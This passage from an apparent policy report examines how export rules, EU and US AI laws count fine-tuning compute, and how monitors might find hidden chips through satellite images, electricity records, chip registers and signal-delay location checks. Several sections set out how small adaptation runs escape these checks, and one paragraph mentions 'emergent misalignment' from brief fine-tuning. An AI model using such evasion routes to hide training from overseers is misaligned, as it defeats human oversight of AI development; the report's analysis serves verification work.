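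In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export policy for some data-center chips, announcing that it would consider applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The server on which AMD ran Kimi K3 uses MI355X chips, which are well above both limits, with a TPP of about 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second.

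ECCN 3A090 also covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in data-center accelerators. It does not cover ordinary RAM modules, although other rules can block sales to particular buyers or for particular uses. MegaTrain and KTransformers substitute this ordinary RAM for the controlled hardware. Nvidia tried to make the RTX 5090 D v2, a gaming card for China, less useful for AI by limiting its computing speed and cutting its memory to 24 GB, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China*. (China then banned the card.) Cutting the memory is less effective against someone who keeps the weights in RAM, since the RTX 3090 in the MegaTrain test also had 24 GB.

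### Whether controlled accelerators are necessary

An uncontrolled gaming card can fully fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model in days, so controlled accelerators only save time. The same is probably true of small LoRA runs on models with up to a trillion parameters. The published tests used RTX 4090s, which are controlled, but the method relies on the server's processor and RAM for most of the work. It doesn't need the extra speed that puts the 4090 over the limit and leaves the 4090D under it. According to KVCache-AI's *KTransformers* project page, KTransformers also added support for Huawei's Ascend chips in October 2025, at least for running models.

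Time becomes the main constraint on larger jobs. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 10 billion tokens would take about eight years at 40 tokens per second, and reinforcement learning would be slower still. All the tests of full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on models with a trillion parameters or more used data-center accelerators, usually dozens or hundreds of them. Chinese buyers evidently still value such chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

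The growth of open models could make adaptation harder for people without such hardware. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024, and Kimi K3 had more than four times as many in July 2026. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 5.6 TB of RAM, more than the 2 to 4 TB that Yuan and colleagues give for an H200 server. The April release of KTransformers halved RAM use in its benchmarks, and the same reduction would bring Kimi K3 within that range, though KVCache-AI has not published such a test. GPU memory per server has grown about as fast as the models, from 640 GB with eight H100s to about 2.5 TB with eight MI355Xs. The largest open models may grow less steadily from now on. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, takes up the same 1.56 TB as its predecessor, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

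The falling hardware requirement matters more for monitoring than the growth of the newest models. Any given model becomes easier to adapt as software and hardware improve, and people who have downloaded it can keep it indefinitely. Model growth puts only the latest and largest models out of reach, perhaps only for a year or two. That can still be a disadvantage for someone with little hardware. In KVCache-AI's medical test, the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored ten percentage points lower than DeepSeek-V3 did without fine-tuning.

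## How AI laws count the compute spent on modifying a model

Export rules control who can buy fast chips, while several newer laws impose duties on the developers of AI models and use training compute to decide which models to cover. A company that modifies someone else's model may have these duties, depending on whose compute counts. The European Union compares the compute used for the modification with that of the original training run, while California adds the two together. A firm might, for example, spend 6 × 10^19 FLOP adapting an open-weight model whose training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The adaptation would use as much compute as training Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens, or about 43 GPU-hours on H100s.

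### The European Union's relative test

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market. Providers generally have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

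The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one that does not. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

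For the firm in the example, a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 280,000 times what it used. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about seven weeks. If the firm did not know how much compute the base model took, its threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 56,000 times what it used.

The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. If a model has P active parameters, the original developer trained it on D tokens, and the modifier fully fine-tunes it on d tokens, the ratio is 6Pd / 6PD, or d/D, so the size of the model cancels out. The modifier therefore crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. With LoRA, which needs less compute per token, the modifier would have to train on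 about half as many. Someone fully fine-tuning Kimi K2 would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

Cursor's training on top of Kimi K2.5 probably exceeds the threshold of a third of the original model's compute, since Cursor says the training took about three times as much compute as the base model. Even a fifth of that would be well over the threshold. Cursor might argue that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines suggested this for models that can only write code, but Hacker and Holweg reject this in *The regulation of fine-tuning* because code is used everywhere from hospitals to financial markets.

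The one-third test has several gaps. It applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider is part of the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. It is also unclear whether several small modifications by one company are counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case they are.

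A modification can also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold without making the modifier a provider. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is only 31% of the original compute. The draft guidelines would have covered this case because, as Hacker and Holweg describe, they had a second test for modifications that first brought the combined compute above 10^25 FLOP. The final version dropped this test, though the Commission could still find the change significant for other reasons.

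The 10^25 figure may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it because tens of models would soon exceed it. If the EU raised it to 10^26, the fallback for models with systemic risk would also rise tenfold.

### The cumulative test in California and New York

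California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents.

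The firm in the example would have a total of 5.000006 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the threshold of 10^26. It would have to repeat its run more than 800,000 times to reach the threshold.

The EU's test compares the modifier's compute with the original model's, while California's counts the total, so the two can give opposite results. If a base model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a modifier adds 10^25, the total exceeds California's threshold, but the addition is only 11% of the original, well short of the EU's threshold of one third. Cursor used several times the original training compute to make Composer 2.5, enough to exceed the EU's threshold, but by the rough estimate made earlier, the total is between 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to reach California's.

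New York has adopted California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, and any model distilled from one of them. The amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause and copied California's definition almost word for word. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

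Two earlier American rules also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that a fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, but only if the base model was above 10^26. A developer could therefore have started from a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trained it further without the fine-tuning rule applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the other rule, a federal export control on model weights called ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind it. The control covered unpublished weights of models above 10^26 operations. The model in the example would have stayed below that threshold whether or not further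 training counted.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Threshold for the example (FLOP) | The firm's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Modification | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^19 |
| EU guidelines, if the base compute is unknown | Modification | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^19 |
| California SB 53 | Original run plus modification | 10^26 | 5.000006 × 10^25 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Original run plus modification | 10^26 | 5.000006 × 10^25 |
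| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Modification, if the base model exceeds 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^19 (base model too small) |

### Whether a modifier inherits the base model's compute

The result under SB 53 would be less clear if the base model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, because it would already be over the threshold before the firm modified it. If the original developer's compute counts toward the firm's total, even a run of a few minutes could make the firm a frontier developer. If it doesn't, the firm could use almost 10^26 FLOP of its own without having any duties.

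Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks SB 53 seems to require counting the base model's compute, since it adds up the compute from all stages of training. But the law puts its duties on frontier developers, and it separately defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Read literally, this refers to computing power that the person used, so a firm that merely downloaded the result of someone else's run would not be a frontier developer, even though its model would be a frontier model. The literal reading seems stronger for a small modifier, but the wording is loose enough that a court could decide either way.

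Both readings have awkward consequences. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which has more than $500 million in revenue and uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. Under the first reading, Airbnb might have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service. Under the second, companies such as Cursor could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight because they built on open models. Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

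Inherited compute can also be hard to determine. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither a company that modifies the model nor a regulator can be sure whether that compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The EU has a fallback threshold for this situation, but California does not. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, though the legislature decides whether to change the statute.

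### Distilled models

Distillation avoids a cumulative count more easily than fine-tuning does, because the student does not contain the teacher's weights and so isn't obviously a modification of the teacher. The original RAISE Act addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training took far less than 10^26 operations. However, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Act covered smaller models only if they cost at least $5 million to build, so it would not have covered a run like the one in the example, which costs a few hundred dollars at most.

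Now that New York has dropped the clause, none of the three laws expressly counts the compute used to train the teacher. The EU guidelines explicitly exclude it, but they do count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating this data takes little compute compared with training a large teacher.

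The omission could matter a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by up to about ten times. They describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. They propose regulating the student whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would likewise presume that a student has its teacher's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. Curl also thinks California may have to count the teacher's compute, but notes that this compute can be as hard to trace as an open-weight base model's.

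### Why lawmakers leave small modifications out

Lawmakers wanted to spare ordinary developers. The findings in SB 53 call for attention to the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Commission likewise set a high threshold so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties, and it expects that few modifiers will currently cross it. A modifier that does cross it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the original model poses systemic risk.

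Pistillo and Villalobos add that regulators could not keep track of small modifications anyway. Fine-tuning is very common because it is cheap. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They also argue that fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general capabilities, and that compute can serve as a rough test of whether it has.

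On this basis, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning toward a threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several. They wrote the proposal for a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report models above 10^26 operations. The 15% comes from the experiments behind the Chinchilla model, in which a model's error in predicting text was proportional to compute^−0.15. The error varied randomly by about 1%, so they required a 2% reduction before concluding that a model had improved. A 2% reduction takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the compute, an increase of 14.4%. In the example, 15% of the original compute would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 125,000 times what the firm used.

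This calculation gives a reason for the number, while the Commission bases its one-third threshold only on its "expectation" that such a large modification will change the model significantly. But the calculation is about predicting text in general. A model can become much better at one task while its general error hardly changes, and adaptation runs usually aim for this kind of improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute.

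### Small runs that change a model's risk

The main criticism of these thresholds is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg point to "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behavior in broad and unexpected ways. They also give the example of an organization that fine-tunes a model on hate speech. A test based only on compute might require neither the organization nor the original developer to assess the result. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, makes a similar criticism and adds that companies may struggle to estimate the compute without information from the original developer.

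In SB 53's findings, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), and Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, propose a hybrid test. A company would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if a structured review, called consequence scanning, showed that the modification created major risks. The review would consider the data and the intended use. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while training on data known to be heavily biased would not. Whether the firm in the example became a provider could therefore depend on what its 100 million tokens contained. This test addresses purpose much more directly than a compute threshold does. But the company performs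 the review itself, and someone hiding a weapons project would be unlikely to report a major risk.

A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, instead suggests comparing the two models directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describe two ways of doing this. One gives each model a score in several broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. The other gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, after correcting for chance:

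agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. They accept that it would not classify a model as new if it had only improved at a few tasks. A model fine-tuned to analyze artillery data might count as the same model as before. The second method could detect such a change if the questions covered artillery. Both methods require access to the original and the modified model, which a monitor watching chips or power meters doesn't have.

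Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that compute might indicate how much a modification changes a model's abilities, but this still needs testing. Researchers would have to modify several models with different methods and amounts of training, measure how much their abilities changed, and set a compute threshold only if compute predicted the change well. A single threshold is unlikely to fit every case, because LoRA and full fine-tuning use different amounts of compute for the same data, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, since they consider that a policy decision.

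EU law already has one rule that depends on purpose instead of compute. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to filter job applications. The company becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if it has done no training. A regulator still has to learn about the new use from the company, a complaint or an investigation.

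### Reliance on developers' own figures

Each of these laws relies on developers to work out whether it applies to them. In the EU, a company may estimate its compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. For example, it can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The firm in the example could enter eight H100s, 5.4 hours and 40%, which gives about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. A cloud company's records could confirm the number of chips and the hours, but the guidelines do not require anyone to check them.

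Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These powers help against a known company that reports false figures, but much less against an unknown one, because the authorities first have to learn that the training took place. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law.

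A firm below the thresholds does not have to report anything, so no one can tell from the lack of a report whether it has modified a model. The original developer may not know either. Orrick concludes that in the EU, responsibility for small modifications implicitly stays with the original provider, although the AI Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they have done. The provider of a commercial model can require this information by contract. Anyone who publishes weights under an open-source license has much less room to do so, because the Act's exemptions for open models depend on users being free to modify them.

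These laws also don't limit how much compute anyone may spend on a modification, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would restrict post-training. The laws largely exclude military projects. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A European defense ministry that adapts an open model solely for military use would have nothing to report under the AI Act, no matter how much compute it used.

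## Studies of which computing sites can be found from outside

Reporting requirements only cover developers who identify themselves. To find the others, a monitor has to locate their computers, usually with satellite images, aircraft or electricity records. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a computing site can get before each of these methods fails. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical as sites shrink.

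### Cooling equipment as the visible clue

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover just 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have so much cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

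A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about 1 MW and needs only air-cooled chillers for cooling. These are long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. Its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning, and 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind. Drones and planes can take sharper pictures, including from the side, but only of the exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

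A single server is much smaller still. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, and that researchers measured a peak of 8.48 kW on one during training. With Parshall's allowance for cooling, such a server adds about 13 kW to a building's load, roughly what eleven average American households use. That is a lot for a home but not for an office building, and a satellite image would show at most another air conditioner.

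### A test with satellite images

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one direct test of the 10 MW limit, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program meant to recognize data centers in satellite images. They report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the four was a small university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites or the false-positive rate, which would matter greatly in a search of a whole country. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one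 analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. The argument from cooling equipment is stronger, at least for the lower end of the scale, where there is no visible difference for a camera to record.

Large sites can also escape detection if the operator hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser studied sites at the top of that range in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) and concluded that disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it on the seabed.

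### Electricity records

A monitor with access to a utility's records can look for customers whose electricity use is high and nearly constant. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data center may run at the same level around the clock. The utility has to agree to share its records, and an operator can stay out of them by generating all its own power on site.

Constant power use doesn't identify a data center, let alone one used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval, and probably an undercount). Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use that much power continuously. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 of them. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW data center, with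 roughly 100 H100-equivalents, has power use similar to that of a cold-storage warehouse, a supermarket with many refrigerators or a telephone exchange. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of comparable customers and conclude that a 0.1 MW load has no distinctive power signature.

"Millions" is too high. Parshall used the same government survey of commercial buildings and found that only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million average more than 25 kW. Few of the larger ones have a flat load, which Parshall measures by load factor (average load divided by peak demand). A typical business has a load factor of around 0.5, while chips that run constantly have one close to 1. In a collection of real meter data, only 6 of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kW had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A national simulation of the building stock contained almost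 none. If the rate from the real meters applied to all of the roughly 492,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would need to visit about 3,700.

### Sixteen chips on their own meter

Under certain conditions, this result extends detection to sites far below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall considers sites with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, because someone could link many of them for one large training run. Such a site uses about 26 kW with cooling. Parshall concludes that if it has its own meter and runs day and night, its average load and load factor will almost always reveal it. But the load-factor data start at 50 kW, so they don't directly cover a site of this size. The 796 buildings are also not a representative sample, and the analysis leaves out metered equipment that isn't in a building, such as pumping stations.

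Utilities have found hidden loads this small before. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison detects electricity that bypasses the meters, so it would miss someone who trains a model and pays the electricity bill.

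Parshall also examined whether equipment further up the grid could detect 16 chips switching on. At a Caltech campus substation carrying about 1 MW, the resulting 26 kW jump would be seven to eight times the usual fluctuation at night, but ordinary equipment causes larger jumps during the day. On a power line at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the same jump would not stand out even at night. A single eight-GPU server would add half as much, which is less than the 18 to 20 kW jumps that occurred at Caltech about once every five nights.

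Chips that draw power through a larger customer's electricity meter are much harder to find. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the chips it hides, which leaves about 235,000 possible US hosts for a 16-chip site. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such sites to finish within two years, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. An adaptation run may need only one site, and inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of the 235,000 hosts for the same 95% chance of finding it. Parshall's yardstick is the US workplace-safety agency, which carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

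### Runs that last hours

Parshall's method looks for chips that run continuously for months. Most adaptation runs are too short to affect the monthly figures it relies on. The table shows what some of the runs discussed earlier would add to an electricity account if each used one server with eight H100s, drawing 13 kW including cooling.

| Run | Time on the server | Electricity | Increase in the month's average load |
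|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens | 40 minutes | 9 kWh | 0.01 kW |
| Kimi K3, 100 million tokens (if memory allows) | 5.5 hours | 70 kWh | 0.1 kW |
| Self-play in *GameSmith*, average | 4 days | 1,200 kWh | 1.7 kW |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 26 days | 8,100 kWh | 11 kW |
| Any run of 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 110,000 kWh | 13 kW |

An average American household uses 70 kWh in about two and a half days. On a company's electricity bill, that amount would be indistinguishable from normal monthly variation. If the company already keeps the server busy with other work, the run may not change the bill at all.

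The last row is more promising for a monitor. Of the existing proposals whose limits Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft treaty gives a figure for post-training, which it would prohibit above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about six months to reach that total. If they had their own meter, it would show the constant load that Parshall's method is meant to find.

At the other extreme, Nvidia rates the RTX 3090, the gaming card in the MegaTrain test, at 350 watts. A workstation with one of these cards could train a model around the clock and draw far less than the 3.8 kW that attracted attention in Sacramento. Parshall's conclusion that hidden chips cannot operate on a household meter applies to groups of 16 H100s, not to this kind of machine.

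### Inspections and intelligence

The classifier and the electricity screen only produce addresses that someone then has to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes routine visits to declared data centers and short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The precedents it cites involve few visits. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, while Parshall's plans for finding small sites usually need hundreds or thousands. A government may be able to inspect that many buildings at home, but it would struggle to get permission to inspect that many in another country.

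A challenge inspection also requires some reason to suspect a particular building. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations, and that remote methods work less well when an operator spreads chips over several smaller sites. Even in the right building, inspectors who arrive after an adaptation run may find only an ordinary server. To find out what the server had done, they would probably need chips that keep a log of their own activity.

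Intelligence agencies can search for computing sites without permission. Baker and colleagues include human, cyber and signals intelligence among their six ways of verifying an agreement, but they say that the effectiveness of intelligence gathering is unclear and that other countries would have difficulty checking its findings. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. Intercepted internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a small run, because the distinctive data exchange between chips stays on the cluster's internal network, or inside the machine if the run uses only one server. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

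Published research may understate what intelligence agencies can do. The agencies have better images than researchers can buy, and can combine those images with intercepted messages, purchase records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this possibility but point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of every kind. For a run on one server, an intercepted message about the project would probably help more than a sharper picture of the building.

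### What a known site reveals about its use

Finding a site does not show what its chips compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research institute studies large AI data centers, mainly with satellite images, permits and company statements. These sources can support detailed capacity estimates, such as the *Google Omaha* page's figures of 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing power for one data center in Nebraska. The page lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as "speculative". If researchers cannot be sure which part of Google uses a site of that size, they have little hope of telling from outside whether someone there fine-tuned a model one afternoon, which might take only eight H100s, or 0.004% of the site's capacity.

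Someone who wants to hide an adaptation run therefore doesn't need a secret building. A ministry could use a few servers in a data center that satellite analysts already know about, and a company could use machines it bought for other work. Searching for hidden sites matters more for agreements on large training runs, but even for those, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following the chips from the factory "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

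## Chip registers and location checks

Tracking chips from the factory requires a register of who owns each chip and where it should be. Each entry might contain a serial number, the buyer's name, and the country or building where the chip will run. Shavit's monitoring scheme depends on such a register. MIRI's draft treaty would exempt groups of up to 16 H100s from registration, so it would not cover a single eight-GPU server, which is enough for many adaptation runs.

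### From the factory to the owner

Production is the easiest stage to monitor because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow each new accelerator through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. In principle it works for runs of any size because it follows every chip, but they concede that diverting chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer of them.

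Sales are harder to follow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors, or many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they know it plans to divert the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds export filings, but these give totals for past shipments and don't show where the chips are now. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central register of chip serial numbers and owners.

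Comparing a register with the chips on site can reveal that some are missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Inspectors can also be deceived. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, and ideally to have the chip prove its identity cryptographically.

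### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Both figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. The table breaks down the end-of-2025 figure and shows how many eight-GPU H100 servers each group's holdings would equal.

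| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Equivalent in eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | 1.8 million |
| CoreWeave (a cloud company) | 0.85 | 106,000 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 69,000 |
| Chinese companies, as one group | 1.12 | 140,000 |
| All others | 3.36 | 420,000 |

The last two rows show the untraced chips. Many of these belong to smaller cloud companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that only about a million chips are truly unaccounted for. Those would still fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, any one of which could fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model in under an hour. To leave fewer than eight chips untraced, a register would have to miss fewer than one in every 2.5 million.

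"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. It estimated each company's purchases mainly from revenue figures and analysts' reports, without following individual chips. For example, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft and credits it with roughly that share of the chips. This is a sensible way to compare companies, but it can't show where a given server is. Epoch AI also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, regardless of who uses them, so an adaptation run on a rented Microsoft server would take place on chips that count as traced.

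### Measuring distance by delay

A register records where a chip should be, and location verification tests whether it is there. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals may not reach chips inside a data center, and researchers have faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study for the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead proposes measuring how quickly a chip answers a message.

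A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

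If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal had half a millisecond to travel each way, so the chip is within about 100 km of the server.

The chip may be much closer than this maximum distance, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and equipment along the way adds delays. In Brass and Aarne's example, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

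### Accuracy and ways to cheat

Brass and Aarne put the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other factors. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that checked a cloud GPU's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but not the other two.

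Reply times are often enough to tell countries apart, but not always. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a reply that reaches a server in Gdansk after 1 millisecond could have come from either. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a reply must reach a server in Seoul in under 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao.

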